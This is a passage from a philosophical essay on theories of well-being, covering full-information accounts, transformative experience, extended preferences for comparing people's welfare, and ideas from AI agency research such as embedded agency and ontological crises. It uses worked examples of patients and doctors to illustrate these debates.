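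Tom's change of values is a harder problem. Even fully informed, he might have cared most about climbing at thirty-nine and about his friends at fifty. Railton relates what is good for a person to the facts about that person at a particular time, so the younger and the older Tom could each be right about his own time. But that doesn't tell us which of them should judge Tom's life as a whole. Sobel called this the problem of "too many voices" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). It seems arbitrary to rely on only one of them, and combining their verdicts requires a way to weigh them against each other.

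### Why better information should count

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that value depends on desires should care about *informed* desires. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to change the battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever your watch showed, its reading would be just as accurate with a flat battery. Enoch argues that, similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's information if there is already a fact about what is good for them and we want them to get it right. But then their informed desires are only evidence of that fact and don't make it true.

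Sobel replies that the fact to get right is what each option would be like. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can see that these steps improve the test without knowing the person's favourite flavour in advance. If Tom wants a cottage by the sea because he pictures the beach where he used to run, his desire is for something he has falsely imagined. He may not want the cottage he would actually get, which is beside shingle that his wheelchair can't cross.

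This is a good answer to Enoch, but it makes the account depend on an adviser who can accurately foresee what every option would be like. Sobel accepts that the account loses its best justification where no one could make such a forecast, and he had argued in 1994 that often no one could. In one of his examples, someone who has already kissed several people can't find out what kissing another would have been like as a first kiss.

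### The hermit and the politician

Suppose Ruth could become a hermit or go into politics, but not both. Her life as a hermit would be at its best when she no longer cared what anyone thought of her, while the high point of her life in politics would be winning a close vote, which would mean little to her if she didn't care about winning. It isn't clear what sort of person could fully appreciate both lives.

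Rosati (1995), who calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, argues that perhaps no one could escape their own standpoint. Someone who decides whether to become more alert to other people's feelings or to shut them out is choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing peach ice cream over liquorice leaves a person's tastes unchanged. Rosati thinks an adviser who could fully appreciate either life would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin objects that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also thinks her argument leaves room for a weaker account, on which the adviser knows only as much as the person being advised is capable of knowing.

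Ruth-Plus could read everything about both lives, but Sobel argues that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them. He also argues that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth-Plus lives each life for forty years and then scores both.

| Which life Ruth-Plus lives first | Score for the hermit's life | Score for the politician's life |
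|---|---|---|
| The hermit's | 80 | 40 |
| The politician's | 50 | 70 |

Suppose a judge spends forty years in silence in the hills and forty years in parliament. Parliament seems mostly noise to her if it comes second, and the hills seem like a fairly restful exile if they do. In either order, she has lived both lives by the end, so it is hard to say what fact either version of her has missed.

We could try to average the two versions. Let *p* be the weight we give to the one who was a hermit first. The two lives then score

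hermit: 80*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 30*p*

politician: 40*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 − 30*p*.

The hermit's life scores higher if *p* is more than one third. With equal weights (*p* = 1/2), it scores 65 against 55, and if *p* is a quarter, it scores 57.5 against 62.5. We can't work out what *p* should be from anything Ruth-Plus learned in the hills or in parliament.

Equal weights are fair only if both versions of Ruth use units of the same size. If we multiply all the scores in the bottom row by three, they describe the same preferences, but the politician's life now wins by 125 to 115. Although both judges are Ruth, this is the old problem of comparing Tom's utility with a stranger's.

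Sobel thinks amnesia is the most plausible way to keep the order of the lives from affecting the judgment. Ruth-Plus, the fully informed version of Ruth, lives one life, forgets it, lives the other, and then gets all her memories back. But the person who wakes up with eighty years of memories isn't much like either the hermit or the politician she had been. Suddenly remembering the hermit's silence alongside a career of speeches may be nothing like living in it. Even ordinary memory may not be enough, since former colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did. Sobel also suspects that the process might drive Ruth-Plus mad, or that after experiencing such heights she would think the ordinary Ruth better off dead. We might think the same about ourselves after a severe brain injury, simply because we were comparing our life with what we had lost.

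*Against utilitarianism*, by Gwern, summarises several defences of the informed adviser against these objections. Anton Tupa thinks a judge could assess a life from knowledge about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never make a mistake. This is a fair reply if Ruth only wants guidance, because she would probably do better to listen to either version of Ruth-Plus than to toss a coin. But if "good for Ruth" *means* what Ruth-Plus would recommend, it is hard to see how Ruth-Plus could be mistaken, and two conflicting recommendations can't both define what is best.

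A reader of Gwern's summary concludes instead that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. A theory of welfare needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness needn't classify every head. A realist can accept this, because it could be a fact, whoever is judging, that Ruth has two good lives open to her and neither is better for her than the other.

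Rosati's other objection is that a person might have no reason to care what her adviser wants. Suppose Ruth has little empathy and often tells her friends their faults. To understand how this affects them, Ruth-Plus, her fully informed self, has to feel some of their discomfort, and may then want Ruth to stop. Ruth can reply that this matters to Ruth-Plus but not to her. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her existing motives. If Ruth already wishes she were kinder, the advice connects with something she cares about, but Rosati's objection still seems to apply if she has no such wish.

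### Asking people who have already changed

Real people have to choose between lives without having tried them all. L. A. Paul thinks this creates a problem even for a choice as familiar as whether to have a child. IAI's *Choosing the self we want to be* explains that she calls an experience epistemically transformative if you have to go through it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes some of your deepest preferences. Having a first child can be both.

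Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that it isn't rational to decide whether to have a child by projecting what it would be like for you. To choose by expected value, you need to give each outcome a value. If that value depends on what the experience is like, and you can't know that beforehand, you can't assign it. The same applies to people who decide not to have children because of how they imagine parenthood.

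The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees, and in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) he repeats his view that people can make the decision rationally. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa explain how this might work in *Expecting the Unexpected*. New experiences partly resemble familiar ones, so we can have partial knowledge of them, and this is often enough to estimate how likely we are to find them desirable.

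Other people's experience can help too. Suppose good surveys showed that 70% of people like Ruth end up 20 units better off after having a child than they would otherwise have been, while 30% end up 10 units worse off. Her expected gain would be

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 14 − 3 = 11.

She could work this out without knowing what it is like to have a child. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy warn that people often explain away discouraging findings. They write that if many parents turn out to be dissatisfied, telling yourself you knew it wouldn't be that way for you is only a rationalisation. But their warning is a reason to take the statistics seriously, rather than to think that they can't help.

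It is harder to say whose values the 20 and the 10 represent. In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have become vampires, and they say it is the best thing ever. Their testimony is good evidence that you would be glad to be a vampire once you were one, but not that you would be better off by your current standards. A hedonist can ignore this difference and ask only whether the vampires feel better. A desire theorist has to decide whether the old or the new desires count, and more testimony won't help with that decision.

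According to Philosophy Break, Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover what the new life would be like. That question might help Ruth decide about politics, but no one would have advised Tom to break his neck for the sake of what he would learn. Wanting to discover something doesn't mean you would be better off for discovering it.

### More than one ideal self

Even if someone inside the world could hold so much information, we would still need to know how to turn Ruth into Ruth-Plus. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers the view that something is valuable relative to a person because they would favour it after some process of idealisation. He discusses everything a person might value, but most of his worries apply to welfare too.

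Full information might change a person beyond recognition. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and he can explain its appeal only by saying that it is "kind of like happiness". The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has just become an alien.

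Much smaller changes raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. If she reads it, she will think it enlightened her, but beforehand it looks to her like brainwashing. It isn't obvious whether her fully informed self should have read it. The order in which she reads things could also matter, as it did when Ruth-Plus lived her two lives. Railton hopes we could reach full information through a series of small changes in belief, but admits that it is a big "if" whether their order would make no difference in the end.

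Requiring only that Ruth know everything would let us choose a process without consulting her values, but more facts won't tell her how to weigh silence against influence if facts alone can't. We could also require her to be calm, imaginative and free of bias, but each addition seems to bring in a value judgement of our own. Carlsmith asks why calm judgements should count for more than heated ones, and what would count as bias when there is no independent truth about value.

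We could instead use whatever process Ruth now favours, but she may be as undecided about this as she is about politics. This would also make her present views about how to reflect the only views she couldn't be wrong about, which is odd if we doubted her other views enough to idealise them. Using the process she *would* favour if she were idealised is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best system. A bad process can also lead people to endorse it, as when someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips describes the brainwashing as a way of discovering what matters.

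crazy88 and the co-author discuss a way to use several ideal selves at once. We would simulate versions of Ruth who had developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade with each other. They propose this as a way for an artificial intelligence to find out roughly what a person values, not as a definition of value, and rough accuracy may be enough for that purpose. As a definition, it would need a reason to prefer one set of voting rules to another. It would also need a reason to give some versions seats and not others, particularly if many of the possible paths would drive Ruth mad.

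Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves can't tell us what to value unless we choose to let them. This may be sensible advice for Ruth, but it is awkward for a realist about welfare. If Alan has to choose which of Tom's ideal selves to believe, he may choose the one who cares most about independence. Alan's standards as the evaluator, *E*, would then affect the verdict through his choice of process, even though every attitude the process uses began as Tom's.

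Railton can reply that facts about Tom determine what is good for him, whichever adviser we imagine. But his comparison with uranium is less helpful here, because physicists can specify the chance of decay without referring to a judge, whereas Railton identifies the facts that matter to Lonnie's good as the ones Lonnie-Plus would rely on. If different processes produce advisers who rely on different facts, we have to choose between the advisers before we know which facts matter.

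### When informed judges would agree

These problems hardly affect Lonnie and his milk. Any sensible process of idealisation will produce an adviser who wants him to drink clear fluids, whatever novels the adviser has read and in whatever order. The choice doesn't turn Lonnie into a different sort of person, a little information is enough to settle it, and further learning won't change his body's need for water. Idealised advisers would probably also agree about relieving the pain in Tom's shoulder. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. So a full-information account may give clear answers about large parts of a life, even if it can't settle whether Ruth should enter politics.

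Informed judges might agree because they have all recognised something that is good independently of them, or because they are made alike. Railton expects people to have similar interests to the extent that they and their situations are similar. If every informed human being wanted friends, both explanations would fit, so we couldn't tell from the agreement alone which was right.

Suppose a fully informed creature from a solitary species, rather than a human, judges Tom's life. It wants no friends itself, but it can see that Tom needs them, just as a vet can see that hay is good for a horse without wanting to eat it. If the creature and Tom's human judges all agree that friendship is good for Tom, they have probably found a fact about Tom. That fact depends on his being human and on his being Tom, but not on who is judging him, which is enough for realism about this part of his welfare.

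Fully informed judges might still disagree about whether Tom's friends are worth more to him than the use of his legs. Even if all informed humans gave the same answer, as the economist John Harsanyi would have expected, a creature from a solitary species might know everything they knew about Tom and give a different one. If Tom's own attitudes settle how much each counts, either the creature or the humans have overlooked something about those attitudes. Otherwise, the humans' agreement may show only that they are alike.

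## Comparing lives by imagining living them

Tom's attitudes may determine whether his friends are worth more to him than the use of his legs. But they can't determine whether a better wheelchair would do him more good than a new hip would do Alan, because we can rescale each man's utilities separately.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think it is sometimes obvious which of two people is better off, or which would gain more. For example, they are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was, and someone who gives five dollars towards mosquito nets loses much less welfare than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. A hedonist could try to explain these facts by comparing brain states, and an objective list theorist by comparing people's circumstances. Explaining them is hardest for theories on which welfare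 consists in getting what one prefers, because these theories start with a separate ranking for each person.

### Being Tom and being Alan

The standard attempt to connect these rankings, which goes back to Harsanyi's work in the 1950s, relies on extended preferences. These are preferences between living one life as one person and living another life as another person. Let (*x*, *i*) stand for living in outcome *x* as person *i*, with *i*'s body, history and tastes. An evaluator's extended preferences rank all such pairs. If the evaluator ranks (*x*, *i*) above (*y*, *j*), then by that ranking *i* is better off in *x* than *j* is in *y*. Ordinary preferences are a special case in which the person stays the same, as when Tom compares his own life with and without the wheelchair.

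Suppose the hospital can afford only one of the two treatments. In outcome *x* it buys Tom the wheelchair, and in outcome *y* it gives Alan the new hip. Priya, a doctor there, imagines being each man in each outcome. We can score the life she would least like, being Tom without the wheelchair, as 0, and the life she would most like, being Alan with the new hip, as 100. We get the other scores from her attitude to risk. For example, she is indifferent between being Tom with the wheelchair for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best life and a 60% chance of the worst, so being Tom with the wheelchair scores 40.

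| Priya's scores | *x*: Tom gets the wheelchair | *y*: Alan gets the hip |
|---|---|---|
| Being Tom | 40 | 0 |
| Being Alan | 70 | 100 |

By Priya's ranking, Alan is better off than Tom whatever the hospital does, but Tom would gain 40 from treatment and Alan would gain 30. Rescaling can't change who gains more, because all four scores are on a single scale. If we double them, the gains become 80 and 60.

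These gains measure welfare only if Priya's gambles depend only on how good she thinks each life is. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, points out that evaluators might also be cautious about risking welfare. Suppose Priya thinks the four lives contain 0, 16, 49 and 100 units of welfare, and her caution makes each score ten times the square root of the welfare. Her scores are then 0, 40, 70 and 100, as in the table, but she thinks Tom would gain 16 units of welfare and Alan 51.

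### Whether anyone can prefer to be someone else

Priya can have a preference about being Tom even though she can't become him, just as people with an incurable illness can prefer to be well. Greaves and Lederman compare these extended preferences with beliefs about oneself. The philosopher John Perry once noticed that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, without realising that it was him. He straightened the sack in his trolley only when he came to believe "I am making a mess", a belief about which person in the shop he was. Similarly, they argue, an extended preference is about which person in the world to be. It doesn't require Priya to imagine a world in which she and Tom are the same person.

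Adler is less satisfied with this. He imagines asking Sue Dean, born in 1980, whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare. If Sue couldn't have been born in another century, she can't take on everything that was true of Cleopatra. She could pretend to be Cleopatra, as if in a story, but preferences about stories are a poor guide to welfare. Sue might find the story of a drug addict's ruin more gripping than a contented accountant's. She might also choose on moral grounds, preferring to be a criminal who goes to prison rather than one who escapes punishment, even though prison is worse for the criminal.

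Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two possible lives for Tom, Priya asks which she would want while caring only about Tom. She can't compare Tom's life with Alan's this way, because she can't care only about Tom and only about Alan at the same time, so she simply judges which of them is better off.

This is a more natural way to compare two lives than pretending to be Cleopatra. But Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement about who is better off is a belief, not a preference, so it can't help someone who wants to use preferences to explain what makes one person better off than another. This isn't a problem for a realist, since a belief about Tom and Alan can be true or false like any other belief.

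### Why Harsanyi expected everyone to agree

If everyone ranked the pairs in the same way, it wouldn't matter which evaluator the hospital asked. Harsanyi thought that, at bottom, they would. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. People's preferences have causes, such as their genes, upbringing and experiences.
2. The laws of psychology are the same for everyone, so two people subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences.
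3. We can describe each life so fully that the description includes all the causes of that person's preferences.
4. Once we have done this, nothing is left that could make two evaluators rank the lives differently.
5. So everyone has the same extended preferences, and we can use them to compare any two people.

Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure and a taste for adventure, while another prefers a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi would say that they seem to disagree only because the comparison leaves out how a person acquires each taste. The economist Kenneth Arrow similarly suggested that if the list of goods includes the ability to enjoy wine as well as the wine itself, everyone should value the items on the list in the same way.

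### Broome's reply

Broome thinks step 4 is wrong. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows he would value knowledge less if he were a financial adviser, but he is comparing the two lives using the values he actually has. He expects a financial adviser, who values an opulent way of life, would rank them the other way round.

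Adding the causes of their values to the description wouldn't remove this disagreement. Alan can read a complete account of how Tom's accident, months on the ward and ten years of friendship changed what Tom cares about, but he won't have lived through them. He still ranks Tom's life by values that came from his own past, including his high regard for independence.

Broome makes the point precisely by separating what a person ranks from what causes the ranking. In one of his examples, a person's preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* depend on their age *t*, and we can represent them by

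*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

Let *c* be 100 and *e* be 10, so that their logarithms to base 10 are 2 and 1. At twenty-five, *U* is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, and at fifty it is 1.5. The person may seem to be better off at fifty. But if we multiply the formula by 100/*t*, we get

*V* = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*,

which represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age. *V* falls from 5 at twenty-five to 3 at fifty. Neither formula tells us whether the person likes getting older, because age is a cause of these preferences and not one of the things they rank.

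Harsanyi's universal formula has the same limitation. We can write it as *U*(*x*, *i*; *φ*), where (*x*, *i*) is the life being evaluated and *φ* is everything that has shaped the evaluator. The formula is the same for everyone, but it gives a different ranking for each value of *φ*. Broome warns against treating the semicolon as a comma, which would make *φ* part of the life being evaluated. Even if the description of (*x*, Tom) includes the causes of Tom's values, Alan's ranking still depends on the causes of his own values.

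This seems to defeat Harsanyi's argument, although people's extended preferences could still agree for some other reason. Perhaps Broome and the financial adviser would agree if both were rational and fully informed. Broome doubts it, because he thinks a person can value either knowledge or luxury more without being irrational or ignorant.

### When every evaluator has a veto

Adler accepts that evaluators may disagree, so he needs a way to combine their rankings. Under the rule he has proposed, one life is at least as good as another only if every evaluator ranks it at least as high. A comparison that passes this test is hard to dispute, but very few would pass. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, point out that if even one person thinks education makes a life worse, the rule can't rank a life with more education above an otherwise similar life with less.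 If one person in 100,000 thought so, a hundred people in a country of ten million could each block the comparison.

If we let the majority decide instead, the ranking can be circular. Suppose three evaluators rank the lives of an academic, a banker and a farmer from best to worst. The first ranks them academic, banker, farmer; the second banker, farmer, academic; and the third farmer, academic, banker. By two votes to one, the academic is better off than the banker, the banker than the farmer, and the farmer than the academic.

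Arrow proved in general that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Some of his conditions are too strong for comparisons of welfare. For example, he required a complete ranking, but perhaps some lives just aren't comparable. Greaves and Lederman drop that requirement and still get a troubling result. They consider rules that:

- follow the evaluators whenever they all prefer one life to another;
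- never rank lives in a circle, and rank A above C whenever they rank A above B and B above C;
- don't favour particular evaluators arbitrarily; and
- compare two lives using only the evaluators' rankings of those two.

They prove that if evaluators' preferences can vary enough, any such rule gives each evaluator a veto, meaning that when an evaluator prefers one life to another, the rule can't rank the second life higher.

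Greaves and Lederman suggest giving up the last condition, so that rankings of other lives can affect the result. One familiar rule of this kind gives each life points for its place in every evaluator's ranking. But if places in a ranking measure welfare, we could look at how high each outcome comes in Tom's and Alan's own ordinary rankings, without asking anyone to imagine being someone else. A more promising rule picks the overall ranking that contradicts the evaluators on as few pairs of lives as possible. Greaves and Lederman think it is worth exploring a version that also counts how much people prefer one life to another, but they don't claim to have found one that works. Different rules could also give different answers about Tom and Alan, and we would then need a reason to choose one.

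### Overruling people about their own lives

Even a good way of combining rankings might conflict with people's preferences about their own lives. Suppose Tom and Alan could move to a house by the sea or stay in town. Each would rather live by the sea, but thinks the other would be better off in town. They rank the four possible lives as follows, starting with the best.

| Tom's ranking | Alan's ranking |
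|---|---|
| Being Alan in town | Being Tom in town |
| Being Tom by the sea | Being Alan by the sea |
| Being Tom in town | Being Alan in town |
| Being Alan by the sea | Being Tom by the sea |

On a preference theory, Tom is better off by the sea than in town, and so is Alan. Both men also rank being Tom in town above being Alan by the sea, and being Alan in town above being Tom by the sea. If they are the only evaluators and we respect everything they agree on, we get

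Tom by the sea > Tom in town > Alan by the sea > Alan in town > Tom by the sea,

so Tom would be better off by the sea than he is by the sea.

We could avoid the circle by requiring Alan to rank Tom's possible lives as Tom does. One argument for this is that Alan has to imagine being Tom before he can compare the lives. Greaves and Lederman reply that two people can imagine the same thing and react differently. They describe an academic, Olga, who thinks so little of bankers' preferences that, if she had to have them, she would want them frustrated. Her attitude is unusual but not inconsistent.

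Perhaps a rational and fully informed Alan would never prefer the worse of two lives and therefore would accept Tom's ranking of Tom's lives. But if rational evaluators can still disagree about which of two people's lives is better, neither life can be better than the other, and we again can't make most comparisons. If rationality requires them to agree about everything, the account becomes circular. A life would be better because rational people prefer it, and they would count as rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this with saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who get their sums right.

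They conclude that extended preferences can't be what makes one person better off than another. Their argument is compatible with using such preferences as evidence of who is better off, or with each evaluator having a separate ranking of lives.

### Comparisons that depend on who makes them

A relativist doesn't have to combine the rankings. Suppose Omar, another doctor, scores life as Tom at 0 without the wheelchair and 20 with it, and life as Alan at 60 without the new hip and 100 with it.

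| Evaluator | Tom's gain | Alan's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 40 | 30 |
| Omar | 20 | 40 |

Priya and Omar agree that the wheelchair would be good for Tom and that the hip would be good for Alan. They may even agree with each man about every choice he could face, including risky ones. If so, any evaluator *E*'s scores for Tom's possible lives have the form

*v*(*x*, Tom) = *au*(*x*) + *b*,

where *u* is Tom's own utility function and *a* is positive. The function *u* is the same for all evaluators, but *a* and *b* can vary with *E*, and evaluators can also use different values for Alan. So Tom's own preferences can settle what is better for him, whoever is judging, while the comparison between Tom and Alan remains evaluator-relative.

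This view is much milder than relativism about welfare, and it avoids the veto. If someone thinks education makes people worse off, comparisons based on that person's ranking will reflect this, but comparisons based on other people's rankings needn't change. But the view also implies that someone who ranked the life of a Roman slave above a comfortable modern life wouldn't be mistaken about which person was better off. The relativist could only reply that hardly anyone ranks them that way.

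We might instead accept only rough comparisons. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models them as an incomplete ranking, which leaves some pairs of lives unranked. This could explain why we are sure about the mosquito net and unsure about the wheelchair. But if the ranking includes only comparisons on which evaluators agree, we still need a reason to ignore the one person who thinks education is harmful.

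### Facts for the preferences to match

Broome thinks extended preferences get the explanation backwards. If Priya took on all of Alan's characteristics, nothing would be left of her own personality, so the life would be exactly as good for her as for Alan. The same is true of Omar, so when he and Priya rank being Alan against being Tom, they are both considering whether Alan is better off than Tom. If Alan is better off, Broome remarks, this "can scarcely be true just because of a preference of mine". At best, Priya's preference reflects who is already better off.

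A relativist can answer that Priya's preference makes the comparison true only relative to Priya. This is consistent, but it has the strange implication that if Priya came to value independence less, Tom might become better off than Alan relative to her, even though nothing had changed for either man. Most of us would say instead that she had changed her mind about them.

In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome is sure that we can compare people's welfare, and concludes that the comparisons must rest on something other than preferences. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he treats the failure of extended preferences as a refutation of ordinalism, the view that we can learn about people's welfare only from their preferences. A realist still has to explain what the comparisons rest on.

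Greaves and Lederman mention two ways to keep the link with preferences. One is to give everybody's worst outcome a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. But if the only choice is between two flavours of ice cream, this makes the choice matter equally to Kate, who cares a great deal about ice cream, and John, who hardly does. Including every outcome they could conceive of would avoid this, but it would assume that the gap between best and worst is the same for everyone. The other way is to suppose that some people want things more strongly than others do, as we assume when we say that one child wants another scoop more than her brother does. If so, how strongly Tom wants the wheelchair is a fact about Tom, and Priya and Omar could both be wrong about it. This seems more plausible, but we would still need a way to measure the strength of different people's desires.

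Broome's realism has limits too. He is sure that some lives are objectively better than others, but he doubts there is any fact about whether an academic's life is better than a financial adviser's. If the same is true of Tom's life and Alan's, Priya and Omar could know everything about both men and still find no fact about which man is better off.

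## What embedded agency implies about evaluating welfare

In practice, Priya and Omar could never know everything about Tom and Alan, partly because doctors are only a small part of the world they share with their patients. Some researchers in artificial intelligence have studied what this means for any person or machine that reasons and acts. Several of the obstacles they describe also face anyone who judges how well a life is going, although their research wasn't about welfare.

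### Judging from outside and from inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he only has to find out which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and nothing in it can change him. Emmy, like everyone we know, is inside the world she is trying to understand. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and they find dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

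Suppose Emmy is judging Tom's life. Because she is smaller than her world, she can't hold a complete model of it. She has to ignore what nearly all of Tom's cells are doing and think about large things, such as his work, his pain and his friends. This is worse than missing a few facts, because learning by ruling out possibilities requires the truth to be among them at the start, and the truth may not fit in Emmy's head. She also can't observe how Tom feels, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent in her position may predict what it sees fairly well and still be badly wrong about quantities it can't observe.

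Emmy also has to include herself in her model of the world. A complete model would contain all of Emmy, so it would have to be as big as she is and couldn't fit inside her head. This means she can't fully check how her past affects her verdict. Alan may know that he values independence partly because of how he grew up, but he can't trace every cause of that value and correct for it.

There is no fixed boundary between Emmy and what she judges, either. Alexei learns about the game only through the screen, and nothing that happens on it changes him. Emmy's tiredness and loyalties, by contrast, are part of the same world as Tom's shoulder, and they affect what she notices about him. A life can even change the person evaluating it. At thirty-nine, Tom pictured life after an accident, and the accident later changed what he cared about.

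So Emmy has no outside view. She can step back from her own outlook, as Nagel recommends, and imagine the world as if nobody in particular were looking at it, but she does so with a brain that is part of the world she is imagining. Demski and Garrabrant borrow Nagel's phrase "views from nowhere" for theories that describe the world from no particular viewpoint, and remark that describing it this way is perhaps strange.

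### Caring about things in one's own model

Emmy's model also limits what she can value. Demski and Garrabrant think it is fair to say that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which represent people and chairs rather than quarks. One advantage is that people can still care about their friends even if physicists completely change their minds about quarks.

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, who works on making artificial intelligence pursue human aims, points out that people care about the world itself, and not just their own opinion of it. If a friend of yours disappeared ten years ago, you want that friend to have had a happy life since then, even though you may never find out. But the things you care about are also parts of your own model of the world. You see patterns of light, infer that there are trees, people and smiles, and infer from a smile that someone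 is happy. In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that we infer instead of observing directly. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, and some of these may not correspond to anything in the world.

Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be content with a false belief that they were. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could count as fulfilling that wish. He calls it a type error to ask whether such values are "actually" satisfied, meaning that the question doesn't apply to values of that kind.

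But he doesn't think everything we value is like a ghost. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the earth. An alien with a completely different model of the world could notice that examining one tree helps it predict what the next will be like. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, the variables in someone's model correspond to, and what "correspond" means here.

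This problem is especially acute for welfare. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* gives another person's inner experience of happiness as an example of something people value but can't, even in principle, observe. When Tom's mother wants his life to go well for him, she is using a variable in her own head to think about him. The phrase "going well for Tom" may refer to something real, as "tree" does, in which case she and Alan are talking about the same thing and at least one of them is wrong when they disagree, or it may refer to nothing, as "ghost" does.

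### When the model changes

People also replace their models. A model's ontology is the set of kinds of things it includes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

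De Blanc suggests translating the goal. Let *U* give the value of each state in the old model, and let *φ* match each state in the new model with the state in the old one that it most resembles. The value of a new state *s* is then

*U*(*φ*(*s*)).

If *φ* matches *s* with several old states, each with some probability, we average their values. De Blanc chooses *φ* so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

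De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best match his program found in ten runs pairs each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end. The new middle square corresponds about half to the old second square and half to the old third.

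If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third square, the same match would give the fourth square of the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5. The middle square's value comes entirely from how the two models line up.

De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models and is impractical for large ones. He also considers avoiding the crisis by defining an agent's goal in terms of what it perceives, since its senses stay the same when its theory changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because perceptions are only a stand-in for the things we care about. A doctor who only wanted her patients to look comfortable would never need to revise her goal, but she would be satisfied with a patient in agony who was too paralysed to grimace.

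### A doctor changes her mind about suffering

Suppose Priya thinks it is bad for her patients to suffer. Early in her career, she thinks suffering is serious damage to a person's body or life, whether or not they feel it. Then she reads *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, which argues that suffering is necessarily an experience. Its central argument is that theories like Priya's can't make sense of suffering that is virtuous and directly contributes to something good, as remorse might. The argument convinces her, so she looks again at four of her patients.

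| Patient | If suffering is damage | If suffering is an experience |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, whose injured shoulder is burning | Suffers | Suffers |
| A man in surgery under full anaesthetic | Suffers | Doesn't suffer |
| A healthy woman having a panic attack | Doesn't suffer | Suffers |
| A man with a broken leg who says that, on morphine, his pain is still there but no longer bothers him | Suffers | Unclear |

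Priya has always valued the absence of suffering, so what should she value now? She could try de Blanc's method. Say she used to give suffering a value of −10 and its absence 0. Her new theory includes a state of feeling pain without minding it, and perhaps the best match makes this state 40% like suffering on her old theory and 60% like its absence. The man on morphine is then in a condition worth

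0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0 = −4.

But the 40% measures how well one state can stand in for another when she predicts what patients will do, such as whether they ask for more tablets. It doesn't measure how bad the man's condition is for him. If two conditions led to the same behaviour but one felt much worse, the method would give them the same value.

Priya would do better to ask why she objected to damage. If she assumed that it always felt terrible, she will be relieved to learn that the man in surgery feels nothing. She can then say that she always cared about how patients felt and was mistaken about which of them felt bad. But if she thinks that being cut open is bad for him anyway, she cared about two things all along and used one word for both. Either way, she can answer by examining what she cares about, without first deciding whether value is relative.

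Priya wouldn't have had to ask any of this if she had only learned that pain signals reach the brain by an unexpected route. Demski and Garrabrant's point about quarks covers that kind of discovery, since it leaves high-level things like pain unchanged. But Priya has changed her mind about one of those high-level things, and Demski and Garrabrant say in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say something about what happens to values in that case.

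A more drastic revision would be to accept illusionism about consciousness. If nothing feels like anything in the sense Priya has in mind, then "how it feels to the patient" doesn't refer to anything real. She could still care whether her patients beg for relief, but she would have to admit that this wasn't quite what she had cared about before.

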